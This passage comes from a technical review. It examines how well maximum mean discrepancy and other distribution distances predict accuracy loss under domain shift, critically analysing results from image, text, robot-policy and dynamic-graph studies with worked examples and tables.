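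The slope depended on how the network was trained. Networks trained with random distortions of the images lost less accuracy per unit of distance than networks trained without them. Doubling the training data from the same region made almost no difference, but training on images from the whole space made a network robust to the shift. So even in this setting, no single slope applies to all networks, and an analyst would have to calibrate each one separately. This is consistent with the trouble Guillory and colleagues had with networks trained on distorted images.

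The linear result is consistent with the idea that similarity between shifts explains the successes. All three types came from one generator, and making any of them more severe moves the test images further from what the training set covers. The $\cos\theta$ from the previous section probably varies little between them, so the loss rises steadily with distance. Caltech breaks this pattern because it is easy despite being far from the training data, and ImageNet-A breaks it because it is much harder than its distance suggests.

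Similarity can't be the whole explanation, though. Xie and colleagues' two test sets with almost the same MMD were both corruptions of the same CIFAR-10 images, yet accuracy on them differed by 19 points. And the lines that Guillory and colleagues fitted on natural shifts carried over fairly well to corruptions. A more direct test would compute the correlation within each type of corruption as severity rises, and then across types at similar accuracies. If MMD did well only within types, an analyst could trust it to track a known problem as it gets worse, such as a lens slowly going out of focus, but not to compare different problems.

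### Recent comparisons

DoC does not always estimate accuracy better than distances do. *Learning to Evaluate* (Pham, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) compared methods for estimating accuracy on unlabelled data, using models that were new to the estimator. On image classification, the mean absolute error was 11.8 points for Deng and Zheng's distance regression and 16.6 for DoC. On a task that turns questions into database queries, the errors were 12.0 and 15.9 points. DoC systematically overestimated accuracy, and Guillory and colleagues saw errors in the same direction for nearly all their natural shifts.

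Their comparison leaves out MMD, but their own method relies on distances between features. It combines the Fréchet distance with two others and learns how these relate to accuracy from a pool of reference models, each tested on many labelled datasets. For a new model, it adjusts only a short vector that describes the model, again using labelled datasets. Its error in predicting accuracy on images was 3.8 points. Using the model's average accuracy on the labelled datasets with the most similar distances gave an error of about 10 points. This suggests that distances can carry much more information about accuracy than a straight line captures, if there is enough labelled data to learn from. The method needs far more of this data than the hospital in the earlier example would have.

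DoC also does badly when the mix of classes changes. In one experiment, *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models* (2026) tested it on classifying heart images with synthetic shifts, using test sets that contained only the two rarest classes. DoC had an error of 14.4 points, hardly better than the 15.1 for plain average confidence. A version that treats each class separately reduced the error to 5.1 points. Counting the inputs above a confidence threshold had an error of 3.2 points, but it was the least accurate method in the image comparison by Pham and colleagues.

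Two other studies from 2026 did include MMD, and neither found a dependable relation between it and accuracy. *RADAR* (2026) compares several scores by their rank correlation with target accuracy on image and text datasets. Excluding PACS, a collection of images in four artistic styles, only the paper's own proposed score had a correlation with the expected sign on every dataset, so MMD lacked the expected sign on at least one.

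*DAUPNet* (2026) describes a system that learns to outline new kinds of object from a few labelled examples. The system was trained on everyday photographs, and the paper used MMD with a Gaussian kernel to measure how far four other datasets were from them. Skin lesions were further away than satellite images (0.4546 against 0.3821), but the system did much worse on the satellite images. The paper's explanation includes the long, thin shape of roads and the heavily textured backgrounds. These features could make satellite images hard even for a system trained on them, in which case some of the poor performance comes from the difficulty of the target data rather than the shift.

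## Many models compared on the same shift

A hospital choosing between several tumour-classification networks needs to know which will make the fewest errors on its slides, the target data. The source and target data are the same for every network, but MMD on features depends on the network as much as on the shift.

The theory also guarantees less here, because the MMD bound limits the difference between source and target error, while the hospital cares about target error itself. Source error is therefore the natural second predictor. It is also the baseline to beat, since it needs no target data.

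### Twelve thousand networks

The main evidence comes from Vedantam, Lopez-Paz and Schwab (2021), in *An Empirical Investigation of Domain Generalization with Empirical Risk Minimizers*. They trained about 12,000 image classifiers by the usual method of minimising average training loss, and looked for properties that correlate with low error on new kinds of data. About 6,000 were small networks trained on RotatedMNIST, a set of handwritten digits rotated by various angles. The rest were ResNet-50s trained on either PACS or VLCS, the latter of which combines four collections of photographs.

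Each dataset has several environments, such as a single angle or artistic style. For each choice of training environments, the researchers trained networks with 100 random combinations of settings such as learning rate and batch size, and tested them on environments left out of training. They call a combination of dataset and environment a condition. They used half of the target images to compute MMD and about 40 other measures, and the other half to measure target error.

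According to its appendix, *An Empirical Investigation of Domain Generalization with Empirical Risk Minimizers* computed MMD on last-layer features, using the biased estimator and a sum of Gaussian kernels $\exp(-\gamma d^2)$, with $\gamma$ set to each power of ten from 0.001 to 1,000. It used the same kernels for every network. Multiplying a network's features by about 3.2 is equivalent to multiplying every $\gamma$ by ten, which changes only the kernels at the two ends of the range. The sum should therefore be less sensitive to the scale of the features than a single kernel would be, though not immune to it.

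Vedantam and colleagues combined MMD and source error in a weighted sum. They fitted the weights by regression on 70% of the data and scored the sum on the other 30%, once with the same weights for all conditions and once with separate weights for each. They always computed the score within each condition and then averaged over conditions.

| Predictor of target error | Spearman correlation | R² |
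|---|---|---|
| Source error alone | 0.712 | 0.608 |
| Gaussian-kernel MMD alone | 0.283 | 0.260 |
| Both, one rule for all conditions | 0.560 | 0.444 |
| Both, a separate rule for each condition | 0.829 | 0.766 |

MMD alone was a poor guide to which network to choose. The 0.283 gives only the strength of the relation, not its direction, because the researchers multiplied each measure by +1 or −1 to make its overall correlation with target error positive. The direction can't be assumed, since for the path norm, a measure of the size of a network's weights, it was the opposite of what is usually expected.

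The third row is stranger because adding MMD to source error made the ranking considerably worse than source error alone, even though the regression could have given MMD a weight of zero. With separate rules, the same two numbers gave a much better ranking.

### How pooling can hide a relation

An invented example shows how this can happen. Four networks, with source errors of 4, 6, 8 and 10%, are tested at two hospitals.

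| Network | Source error | MMD at A | Target error at A | MMD at B | Target error at B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4% | 0.25 | 23% | 0.75 | 13% |
| 2 | 6% | 0.05 | 21% | 0.55 | 11% |
| 3 | 8% | 0.35 | 29% | 0.85 | 19% |
| 4 | 10% | 0.15 | 27% | 0.65 | 17% |

At both hospitals, target error in percentage points is exactly source error plus 20 times MMD plus a constant, which is 14 at A and −6 at B. Hospital B's slides look less like the source but are easier to classify.

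Within each hospital, the Pearson correlation between MMD and target error is 0.71. If all eight points go into one calculation, it is −0.62, because the hospital with the larger MMDs has the lower errors. A single regression on all eight points gives

$$\text{target error}=19+\text{source error}-13.3\times\text{MMD}.$$

Least squares gives MMD a weight with the wrong sign for choosing a network, because it minimizes the total squared error over all the points, and most of what MMD can explain in this table is the difference between the hospitals. The rule ranks the four networks in the order 1, 3, 2, 4 at each hospital, but the true order is 2, 1, 4, 3, so its Spearman correlation with target error within a hospital is zero. Source error alone has a correlation of 0.6, and a separate rule for each hospital ranks the networks correctly.

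The real results show the same pattern in a milder form, with the separate rules ranking highest, source error second and the common rule last. The conditions of Vedantam and colleagues differed in more than the shift. They used two very different kinds of network, and some target environments are harder than others for any network. A common rule has to account for all these differences with one constant and one weight for MMD.

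Separate rules also have the advantage that each can give MMD whichever sign fits its condition. If MMD rose with error in some conditions and fell as error rose in others, its average correlation with error would be close to zero, but every separate rule could still use it well. The 0.829 therefore doesn't show that a larger MMD consistently goes with more errors.

There is some evidence that the direction of the correlation did vary. The R² of 0.260 for MMD alone probably comes from lines fitted condition by condition. If so, it corresponds to a typical correlation of about 0.5, positive or negative, which is well above 0.283. Part of the difference could arise because R² measures the fit of a straight line, while 0.283 is based on rank order. If the direction varied, it probably varied more within datasets than between them, since Vedantam and colleagues list MMD among the measures whose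 average correlation had the same sign on all three datasets.

An extra adjustable weight doesn't by itself explain the gain from separate rules. Sharpness, which measures how sensitive a network is to small changes in its weights, also got an extra adjustable weight, but the correlation rose only from 0.712 to 0.713. MMD contains information about target error that source error lacks. By R², it was the best measure to combine with source error in the main comparison. By rank correlation, the Jacobian norm, which measures how much a network's output changes when its input changes slightly, was marginally better at 0.834.

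### What a separate rule requires

To fit a separate rule, the analyst needs the target errors of many networks in that same condition. The hospital would have to test perhaps 70 networks on annotated slides from the new site, then use their errors to predict how a 71st network will do there.

But once the new hospital has labeled enough slides to measure the errors of 70 networks, it can use the same slides to measure the errors of a 71st. Prediction would save effort only if the labels were no longer accessible, or if each network needed its own expensive trial. The regression of Guillory and colleagues can at least be applied to a target set with no labels, because it takes its labels from other shifts.

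The common rule is much closer to what a hospital could use, since its weights might come from other sites. Even this test favors the method, because the data used to fit the rule included networks from the conditions on which it was scored. MMD hurt the common rule, but some other measures did not. The entropy of a network's predictions on the target, which is high when the network spreads its probability over many classes, had a correlation of 0.734 alone and 0.777 when combined with source error. Computing it requires no target labels and no comparison with source features. A six-part rule containing source and target entropy, two versions of MMD, sharpness and source error reached 0.804. Source error and target entropy already achieved most of that, so MMD can't have added much.

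The second version of MMD compared only the means and covariances of the features. Its correlation was just 0.100 alone, but it reached 0.733 when combined with source error under the common rule, against 0.560 for the Gaussian version. It isn't obvious why the Gaussian version did better alone but worse in combination, which is the use that matters most in practice.

Vedantam and colleagues list MMD among the "good predictors" in their abstract, which is surprising given these numbers. In the same year, Guillory and colleagues concluded that distances like MMD are unreliable. The two conclusions are compatible because Guillory and colleagues fitted a rule on some shifts and tested it on others, while the favourable result for MMD depends on fitting a new rule for each shift. Vedantam and colleagues also say they are looking for leads for future theory, not a measure to use in practice. For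 that purpose, 0.829 is interesting, and 0.283 compares well with the results for measures from existing theory.

The researchers trained another 3,000 networks on VLCS with Deep CORAL, which gives features from different training environments similar means and covariances. Most measures performed about as well as before, but the Jacobian norm and both versions of MMD did not. This makes sense for MMD, which measures the kind of difference that Deep CORAL's training objective directly alters. A rule fitted to ordinary networks may therefore fail on networks trained to align their features.

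### The bound of Ben-David and colleagues on trained networks

Vedantam and colleagues set out to test the bound of Ben-David and colleagues, which is the sum of the source error, a divergence between source and target, and the term $\lambda$. They estimated all three parts in the feature space of each network.

The bounds were loose because the divergence was large: a domain classifier could easily tell source features from target features. $\lambda$ was small, so for most networks a single classifier on top of the features could have done well on both source and target. Many networks still classified the target images well. This resembles the upward shift in the earlier two-class example, where source and target are easy to separate in a direction that the classifier ignores.

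A loose bound could still rank networks correctly if it exceeded each network's target error by the same amount. The next table gives the bound's Spearman correlation with target error. Of the two versions of $d_{\mathcal{H}\Delta\mathcal{H}}$, one treats all source environments as one dataset, and the other averages the divergence from each source environment to the target.

| Divergence in the bound | Full bound | Without λ |
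|---|---|---|
| $d_{\mathcal{H}}$ | 0.215 | 0.027 |
| $d_{\mathcal{H}\Delta\mathcal{H}}$, sources combined | 0.509 | 0.152 |
| $d_{\mathcal{H}\Delta\mathcal{H}}$, averaged over sources | 0.496 | 0.136 |

Only the right-hand column is relevant to an unlabelled target, since $\lambda$ requires target labels, and the correlations in that column are close to useless. Without $\lambda$, the bound is source error plus a divergence. Source error alone had a correlation of 0.712, so adding the divergence made a good ranking much worse. The bound gives both terms a fixed weight, and the divergence varies enough to obscure differences in source error. When the researchers fitted the weights separately in each condition, adding a closely related version of the combined-sources divergence raised the correlation to 0.772. As with MMD, the divergence contains some information, but setting its weight requires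 labelled target results.

Tighter bounds did not reliably rank networks better. On RotatedMNIST, the bound averaged over sources was close to the true error and had a correlation of 0.422, while on VLCS its correlation was 0.567. Estimation noise may explain some of this. When the researchers re-estimated $d_{\mathcal{H}\Delta\mathcal{H}}$ for RotatedMNIST networks on random subsets of the data, the average was only two to three times the standard deviation, compared with about 22 times for $d_{\mathcal{H}}$. But noise can't be the main problem, because the bound with $d_{\mathcal{H}}$, the quantity they could measure most precisely, ranked the networks worst.

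### Choosing validation data by MMD

MMD is weak at ranking finished networks, but it may be more useful for choosing the data on which to compare them. Developers usually hold out a random part of the source data as a validation set and keep the settings that do best on it. This set resembles the training data, so it can favour settings that work only on similar data. Napoli and White (2024), in *Clustering-Based Validation Splits for Model Selection under Domain Shift*, instead split the data so that the MMD between the training and validation sets is as large as possible.

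Trying every possible split would be hopeless, but there is a shortcut. Let $S$ be all the development data, $T$ the training part and $V$ the validation part, and let $\mathrm{SS}$ be the sum of squared distances from a group's mean in the kernel's function space. Then

$$\mathrm{MMD}^2(T,V)=\frac{|S|}{|T||V|}\big(\mathrm{SS}(S)-\mathrm{SS}(T)-\mathrm{SS}(V)\big).$$

The total $\mathrm{SS}(S)$ doesn't depend on the split. If the sizes of the two parts are fixed, maximising MMD therefore means making each part as compact as possible, which is the aim of the standard clustering method k-means. The algorithm alternates between two steps:

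1. Compute the distance from every input to the centre of each part.
2. Reassign the inputs to reduce the total squared distance, while keeping 20% of the data for validation and the same mix of classes in both parts.

Without the second condition, the split could put most of one class into the validation set. No round increases the total, so the procedure always stops, though possibly at a split that isn't the best overall.

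Napoli and White tested this on six datasets, including the tumour patches from several hospitals, recordings of humpback whales and photographs from wildlife cameras. Choosing settings on a random validation set gave an average target accuracy of 74.7%. Holding out a whole source environment gave 75.6%, and the clustered splits gave 77.0% with a Gaussian kernel and 77.7% with a linear one. Choosing with labelled target data gave 80.1%, so clustering closed roughly half the gap between random validation and labelled target data. Napoli and White picked datasets and training methods for which this gap was large, so that there was room for improvement.

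Changing the split also changes the training set, which could have produced the gain by itself. To check, Napoli and White trained on each kind of split but chose all the settings using labelled target data. Average accuracy was then 80.1% with random splits and 80.2% and 80.4% with clustered ones. The gain therefore came from choosing better settings.

The August 2024 version of the paper also reports a pooled Spearman correlation of 0.63 between target accuracy and the MMD between training and validation data, and a later version still describes the correlation as strong. A positive correlation is expected here because neither sample comes from the target, and the idea is that a larger MMD makes the validation set harder and more informative, which should lead to higher target accuracy.

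The correlation of 0.63 is based on 30 points, from the same five kinds of split on each of six datasets. Napoli and White rescaled both MMD and accuracy within each dataset before pooling, which prevents differences between datasets from distorting the result as they did for the two hospitals. But the clustered splits have a large MMD by design, so the correlation may mostly reflect that they gave higher accuracy than random ones. Within individual datasets, the correlation was positive for all except PACS, though each dataset had only five points.

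The tumour patches gave the clearest pattern:

| Split | MMD × 1,000 | Target accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.01 | 84.0% |
| Random, with blended validation images | 5.4 | 85.1% |
| One hospital held out | 14.3 | 85.6% |
| Clustered, linear kernel | 108.3 | 87.2% |
| Clustered, Gaussian kernel | 206.0 | 87.3% |

The rows fall in the same order by MMD and by accuracy, but MMD almost doubles between the last two while accuracy rises by only 0.1 points. Napoli and White also tried two clustered splits that kept the mix of hospitals equal in both parts. The one using the Gaussian kernel had an MMD of 183.1 and an accuracy of 85.6%, no better than holding out one hospital. Including both extra splits lowers the Spearman correlation from 1 to about 0.85. The accuracies have standard errors of up to 1.3 points, so even the perfect order could be partly due to chance.

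These results are good evidence for clustered validation sets, but they provide little evidence about whether MMD between source and target predicts how much accuracy a given network will lose.

### Checkpoints of a robot policy

The models compared on one shift can also be checkpoints of a single model, saved at different stages of training. Ruiz and colleagues, whose MMD settings appeared earlier, did this with Pi0, a pretrained model that controls a robot arm from camera images and written instructions. They trained it on ten tasks in turn, saved a checkpoint after each, and repeated this for four groups of tasks. They kept some earlier examples in the training data to stop the model from forgetting.

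This worked on familiar scenes, where training after the model had learned a task changed its success rate by less than 4 percentage points on average in every group. On altered versions of the same tasks, with changes such as a different camera angle or starting position, the success rate fell by an average of 40, 48 and 42 points in three groups. It fell by 16 points in the last group, where it had averaged only 18% to begin with.

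Success on familiar scenes thus stayed nearly constant while success on altered scenes collapsed, which is close to an ideal setting for testing whether MMD tracks the loss. But Ruiz and colleagues do not report a correlation between MMD and success. They report the agreement between MMD patterns described earlier, and that success followed a similar pattern for every kind of alteration in the two easier groups, with average correlations of 0.73 and 0.82. These results do not show whether the MMD patterns match the success patterns.

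In the two harder groups, success on earlier tasks was mostly zero, but the MMD patterns for different alterations still agreed with each other. So at least some of the variation in MMD in these groups did not correspond to differences in success.

Even a strong correlation would be hard to interpret, because the model's actions determined which frames went into the MMD. When a robot misses a bowl and waves its arm over the table, its camera records scenes that a successful robot's camera never would, so failure can raise the MMD. This MMD also would not save any trials, since someone has to run the robot in the altered scene to collect the frames and could watch whether it succeeds. Computing MMD on the same recorded frames for every checkpoint would avoid both problems. Ruiz and colleagues used such recordings, but for a different measure that compares a task's features at two checkpoints.

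## Many pairs of training and test sets

A researcher with annotated slides from eight hospitals can train a classifier on each hospital's slides and test it on those from the other seven, which gives 56 pairs of training and test sets. The correlation between MMD and the accuracy gap across these pairs indicates whether researchers can use MMD to distinguish risky transfers from safe ones when the classifier, source hospital and target hospital all vary.

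Most studies of this kind use text, because labelled text exists for many topics and styles. Researchers call each of these a domain.

### Fifty-six pairs from eight domains

The 56 pairs are not independent observations. The seven pairs with the same training hospital share one network and one source accuracy, so if that network trains badly, it affects all seven points. The seven pairs with the same test hospital share one set of slides. If one fixed network supplies all the features, MMD is also the same in both directions, so there are only 28 different distances.

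An ordinary significance test assumes that the pairs are independent, so its p-values are too small. A permutation test can allow for the dependence between pairs by shuffling hospitals instead of pairs. The researcher keeps the table of accuracy gaps as it is, shuffles the hospitals' names in the table of distances, and recomputes the correlation.

Some papers acknowledge the problem. *How Much is Left?* (2026) trains one small predictor per dataset on a language model's activations and tests each on the other datasets. It notes that results from the same training set are not independent, and treats its pooled counts only as summaries.

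*Detecting the Machine* (2026) tests five detectors of AI-written text, trained on ChatGPT's answers, on answers from five other language models. The distance from ChatGPT's text depends only on the language model, so the 25 detector-model pairs have only five different distances. On one dataset, the paper reports a correlation of −0.443 between distance and loss of performance, with a p-value of 0.027. That p-value assumes 25 independent points, so it overstates the strength of the evidence.

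### Three language tasks

The most direct comparison of MMD kernels comes from Kashyap, Hazarika and colleagues (2020), in *Domain Divergences*. They fine-tuned DistilBERT, a small pretrained language network, on three tasks:

- Part-of-speech tagging marks each word as a noun, verb and so on. The eight domains included emails, reviews and blogs.
- Named-entity recognition finds the names of people, places and organisations. Its eight domains included news, telephone conversations and Twitter posts.
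- Sentiment analysis sorts reviews into positive and negative. The five domains were clothing, baby products, books, cameras and movies.

This gave about 130 transfers from one domain to another. For each, they measured the performance loss and 12 divergences, including MMD with four different kernels. They computed MMD on averaged final-layer features, using 1,000 random sentences per domain, and averaged three runs. The table shows how well some of the divergences correlated with the loss.

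| Divergence | Part of speech | Named entities | Sentiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMD, Gaussian | 0.402 | 0.221 | 0.543 |
| MMD, Laplacian | 0.389 | 0.273 | 0.623 |
| MMD, rational quadratic | 0.248 | 0.495 | 0.614 |
| MMD, energy | 0.244 | 0.447 | 0.521 |
| Proxy A-distance | 0.477 | 0.426 | 0.538 |
| Jensen–Shannon, word frequencies | 0.407 | 0.484 | 0.709 |
| Rényi, word frequencies | 0.392 | 0.382 | 0.716 |
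| Cosine distance | 0.018 | 0.223 | −0.012 |

All the MMD correlations have the expected sign, but most are modest, and the best kernel differs by task. For named entities, the best kernel's correlation is more than twice the worst kernel's. Comparing kernels as this table does requires the true losses, so someone who uses MMD because they have no labels can't choose a kernel this way.

The Jensen–Shannon divergence measures how much two word-frequency distributions differ, using the 10,000 most common words left after removing stop words such as "the". It needs no neural network, yet it beat every version of MMD on part-of-speech tagging and sentiment analysis, and came within about 0.01 of the best version on named entity recognition. Kashyap and colleagues recommend it and the proxy A-distance as strong baselines.

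### A bandwidth of 0.05

These results are probably a poor test of the Gaussian and Laplacian kernels. Kashyap and colleagues used their software's default bandwidth of 0.05, which is tiny for a network with hundreds of features per sentence. At that setting, the similarity between almost any two different sentences could be practically zero.

Their silhouette scores also suggest that this happened. These scores measure whether each sentence is closer to its own dataset than to the nearest other one, and they are zero if all distances are equal. With the Gaussian and Laplacian kernels, the scores were within 0.003 of zero on every task, while the energy kernel, which has no bandwidth, gave scores between −0.08 and −0.12. If most similarities were near zero, the Gaussian MMD would depend mainly on the few pairs of nearly identical sentences.

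The rational quadratic kernel decays much more slowly, so the small bandwidth should have hurt it less. On the first two tasks, its correlations were close to those of the energy kernel and unlike those of the other two kernels, which fits this explanation. The table therefore doesn't establish that a Gaussian kernel is worse than a rational quadratic one for named entities, because a Gaussian kernel with a median bandwidth might have done as well.

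### Odd domains and different annotators

A few unusual domains can produce much of a correlation. In the sentiment data, movie reviews differ from all the product reviews. In the scores Kashyap and colleagues published, the average loss was 10.6 points for transfers into or out of movie reviews and 4.3 points for transfers between products. A distance that only separated movies from products would therefore correlate well with the loss. But the permutation test would give it a p-value of 0.2, because 24 of the 120 ways to reassign five domains leave movies in place.

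The eight named-entity domains come from three annotation projects, with six from OntoNotes. Transfers within OntoNotes lost 15.6 points on average, while transfers between projects lost 30.4. Some of this difference could come from concept shift, because the projects have different rules about what counts as a name. MMD does not detect concept shift directly, but it can correlate with it here because both the text and the rules change between projects. This correlation would not carry over to a new domain annotated under the old rules.

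### Sixteen kinds of review

In *Multi-Source Domain Adaptation for Text Classification via DistanceNet-Bandits*, Guo, Pasunuru and Bansal (2020) used a larger set of reviews, covering 16 domains. They trained a recurrent network on each domain and correlated its accuracy on the others with five measures of the distance between domains. They computed the distances on 200 reviews per domain, using sentence features from a separate pretrained model.

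| Distance | Pearson correlation with accuracy |
|---|---|
| Cosine distance between means | 0.79 |
| Straight-line distance between means | 0.67 |
| Fisher discriminant | 0.65 |
| MMD, Gaussian | 0.59 |
| CORAL (difference in covariances) | 0.39 |

The correlations are positive, although accuracy should fall as distance grows. Guo and colleagues describe higher values as better, so they presumably flipped the sign. If they also counted the 16 cases in which the training and test domains are the same, the correlations would be stronger, because those cases combine a small distance with high accuracy.

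The straight-line distance between means is MMD with a linear kernel, so the simplest form of MMD did better than the Gaussian form. Linear MMD was also the only distance that was smaller within each of the 16 domains than between that domain and any other. This was true for 15 domains with cosine distance and with Gaussian MMD. Cosine distance predicted accuracy better than linear MMD, although it was slightly worse at telling domains apart.

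Cosine distance was the best predictor here, but it had no relation to the loss in the sentiment results of Kashyap and colleagues, who used five domains from the same collection. The two studies used different features and numbers of domains. They also computed cosine distance differently, since Kashyap and colleagues compared individual sentences. Guo and colleagues predicted accuracy, while Kashyap and colleagues predicted the loss of performance.

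### Source drop and target drop

The choice of accuracy-loss measure matters because some domains are harder than others. Calderon, Porat and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Robustness of NLP Models to Domain Shifts*, distinguish two measures. The source drop is a model's accuracy on its source domain minus its accuracy on the target domain. The target drop replaces the source accuracy with the accuracy of a model trained and tested on the target domain.

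In this invented example, hospital B has an old scanner that produces blurred slides.

| | Tested at A | Tested at B |
|---|---|---|
| Trained at A | 94% | 76% |
| Trained at B | 86% | 80% |

A's classifier has a source drop of 94 − 76 = 18 points at B. A classifier trained on B's own slides gets only 80% there, so the target drop is 4 points. The other 14 points come from the difference in difficulty between the two hospitals, not from a failure to generalise. B's classifier has a source drop of −6 points at A, because it does better there than at B. Its target drop is 8 points, because it does worse at A than a classifier trained there.

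In general, if $a_{ij}$ is the score of a model trained on domain $i$ and tested on domain $j$,

$$\underbrace{a_{ii}-a_{ij}}_{\text{source drop}}=\underbrace{a_{jj}-a_{ij}}_{\text{target drop}}+\underbrace{a_{ii}-a_{jj}}_{\text{difference in difficulty}}.$$

In the results of Guo and colleagues, the source drop and the target drop rank two transfers in opposite order. Their network reached 87.2% when trained and tested on clothing reviews, and 73.8% when trained and tested on movie reviews. Trained on clothing and tested on movies, it reached 65.8%, a source drop of 21.4 points and a target drop of 8.0. Trained on movies and tested on clothing, it reached 67.3%, a source drop of 6.5 points and a target drop of 19.9.

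Movie reviews are thus hard for any model, and probably also far from most of the product reviews. This combination could explain part of the correlation between distance and accuracy, and Guo and colleagues do not separate the effect of distance from that of difficulty.

The target drop is better for studying whether a distance tracks the harm done by a shift, but less useful to someone about to deploy a model. Calculating it requires enough labelled target data to train another model, and the 18 points of accuracy lost at hospital B are real errors whatever their cause.

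### What a symmetric distance can predict

Difficulty has a more limited effect on the results of Kashyap and colleagues. If one network supplies all the features, MMD is the same from $i$ to $j$ as from $j$ to $i$, while the difference in difficulty keeps its size but changes sign. When a study includes both directions of every pair, the two directions cancel, so the Pearson correlation between MMD and the difference in difficulty is zero.

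In such a study, difficulty can't create a correlation between MMD and the source drop, but it adds variation that MMD cannot explain. MMD has the same covariance with the source drop as with the target drop, so its two correlations differ only through the standard deviations:

$$r_{\text{target drop}}=r_{\text{source drop}}\cdot\frac{\text{standard deviation of source drop}}{\text{standard deviation of target drop}}.$$

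For named entities, the published scores give standard deviations of 17.3 and 12.6 points. If the reported correlations are Pearson correlations, the 0.495 for the rational quadratic kernel becomes 0.68 for the target drop. For sentiment the two standard deviations are closer, and the Laplacian kernel's correlation rises from 0.623 to about 0.68. (The published part-of-speech scores don't support the same calculation, because two of the rows are almost identical, which looks like a copying error.)

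A symmetric distance can at best predict the average loss of each pair's two directions, which limits its correlation with the source drop. For named entities, a distance that predicted this average perfectly would have a correlation of only 0.54, so 0.495 is close to the maximum. For sentiment, the maximum is about 0.7, and the word-frequency divergences reach it. These results are therefore more favourable to MMD than the raw correlations suggest.

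MMD has the same value whichever of two datasets is used for training, even when scores fall in one direction and rise in the other. A network trained on CoNLL 2003, a standard collection of news stories, scored 53 points lower on Twitter posts than on the CoNLL test set. A network trained on the Twitter posts scored 16 points higher on CoNLL than on the Twitter test set.

This argument doesn't apply to studies that measure MMD in each trained network's own feature space, as the study of power relays does. In those studies, MMD can differ between the two directions and can correlate with difficulty.

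### Drops on seven tasks

Calderon and colleagues measured both drops across more than 14,000 domain shifts, using 21 models and seven language tasks. They used the Jensen–Shannon divergence on word frequencies because it had the highest average correlation in the work of Kashyap and colleagues, and they did not test MMD. The table gives their Spearman correlations for fine-tuned networks, averaged over models.

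| Task | Average drop (points) | Divergence and source drop | Divergence and target drop | Difficulty and source drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | 3.45 | 0.43 | 0.73 | 0.53 |
| Sentiment about specific aspects | 22.99 | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.51 |
| Inference between sentences | 2.72 | 0.02 | 0.16 | 0.91 |
| Question answering | 0.60 | −0.02 | 0.02 | 0.86 |
| Question generation | 0.17 | 0.02 | 0.19 | 0.98 |
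| Summarisation | 0.93 | 0.07 | 0.15 | 0.98 |
| Title generation | 1.24 | 0.09 | 0.38 | 0.96 |

On five of the seven tasks, the divergence was almost uncorrelated with the source drop, while the difference in difficulty was very strongly correlated with it. The second correlation is strong partly because the source drop is the sum of the difference in difficulty and the target drop. If the target drop barely varies, the correlation has to be close to 1.

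The divergence correlated better with the target drop on every task. Calderon and colleagues take this as further evidence that the target drop is the better measure of robustness. But some of the improvement follows from the algebra above, because the Jensen–Shannon divergence is symmetric and the target drop varied less on all seven tasks. The algebra, which is exact only for Pearson correlations, would explain a rise in the sentiment correlation from 0.43 to about 0.47, so most of the rise to 0.73 must have another cause.

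The two tasks with the largest average drops also had the strongest correlations with the divergence. If moving between domains lowers scores by only 0.17 points on average, there is hardly any loss to predict, and noise in the scores can hide any relation. The weak correlations on such tasks are therefore not very worrying for someone who wants a warning of large losses.

Calderon and colleagues also tested large language models with four worked examples from the source domain in the prompt and no fine-tuning. The divergence was a weak predictor of the target drop, with an average correlation that never exceeded 0.26. This makes sense because four examples adapt a model to the source domain much less than fine-tuning does.

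### Nine dynamic graphs

*Attention Dispersion in Dynamic Graph Transformers* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports the strongest recent correlations for MMD. A dynamic graph is a record of who interacted with whom and when, such as emails between employees or votes that countries cast together. The models predict whether two members will interact at a given time. Zhang and colleagues trained them on the first 70% of each record, validated them on the next 15% and tested them on the last 15%.

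They measured MMD between the training and test periods using features from one of the models, DyGFormer, and compared it with average precision. Average precision is high when a model ranks real interactions above invented ones, and guessing gives about 50% when there are equal numbers of each. Across nine datasets, the Pearson correlations between MMD and average precision ranged from −0.81 to −0.93 for three transformer models, including results on members absent from the training data.

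The last column gives the results of DiffDyG, a new model that Zhang and colleagues propose.

| Dataset | MMD | DyGFormer | DiffDyG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit posts | 0.257 | 98.8% | 99.6% |
| Wikipedia edits | 0.271 | 98.8% | 99.6% |
| Student messages (UCI) | 0.340 | 95.5% | 98.5% |
| Online courses (MOOC) | 0.355 | 86.5% | 97.0% |
| Canadian Parliament | 0.372 | 97.4% | 99.6% |
| Enron emails | 0.457 | 91.3% | 98.8% |
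| UN trade | 0.476 | 66.5% | 99.0% |
| US legislators | 0.697 | 71.1% | 87.5% |
| UN votes | 0.752 | 55.6% | 88.8% |

A correlation of −0.81 from nine independent points has a 95% confidence interval from about −0.96 to −0.32, which is wide but excludes zero, so chance is not the main concern. The three models do not triple the evidence, because they share the same nine datasets and MMD values.

The bigger problem is that the effect of shift can't be separated from the difficulty of the task. Predicting UN votes, for example, might be hard even without any change over time. The outcome is the raw score on the test period, with no score on held-out interactions from the training period, so the source drop can't be calculated. The target drop isn't available either. Each dataset also appears in only one pair, so differences in difficulty can't cancel as they do when a study tests both directions.

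The three datasets with the worst scores under DyGFormer also record time coarsely, in years or sessions of Congress. They have 12 to 72 steps each, while five of the others record individual moments and have more than 18,000 steps each. Coarse timing could make prediction harder and also make the test period look different. It can't explain everything, because DyGFormer does very well on the Canadian data, which have only 14 yearly steps. Without the three worst datasets, the correlations for the three models weaken to between −0.59 and −0.75. None of these is statistically significant with six points, though the narrower range of MMD would weaken them anyway.

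On the same UN trade data, the new model raises average precision from 66.5% to 99.0%. Good predictions were therefore possible despite the shift and the difficulty of the data, and most of DyGFormer's trouble there came from the network. Zhang and colleagues argue that a shift over time makes standard transformers spread their attention too thinly over past interactions. Changing only the attention mechanism in DyGFormer raised its score on UN trade by 24 points, and the gains for all three older models were largest on datasets with high MMD. These results support their explanation, although datasets where the old models already scored 99% had no room for a large gain.

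The correlation between the MMD values in the table and average precision is almost the same for the two models, −0.89 for DyGFormer and −0.91 for DiffDyG, even though DiffDyG eliminates most of the errors. But in the fitted lines, an extra 0.1 of MMD goes with a loss of 8.1 points for DyGFormer and 2.5 points for DiffDyG, so a line fitted to DyGFormer would badly underestimate DiffDyG's average precision on the shifted datasets.

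### Embeddings and large language models

Keeping the target fixed and varying the training set removes differences in target difficulty. In *DataPrep-Bench*, Liang, Cai and colleagues (2026) did this for six subjects by fine-tuning language models on many candidate datasets and testing the models on fixed benchmarks for each subject. They then asked which measures of a candidate dataset could have predicted the final score before training.

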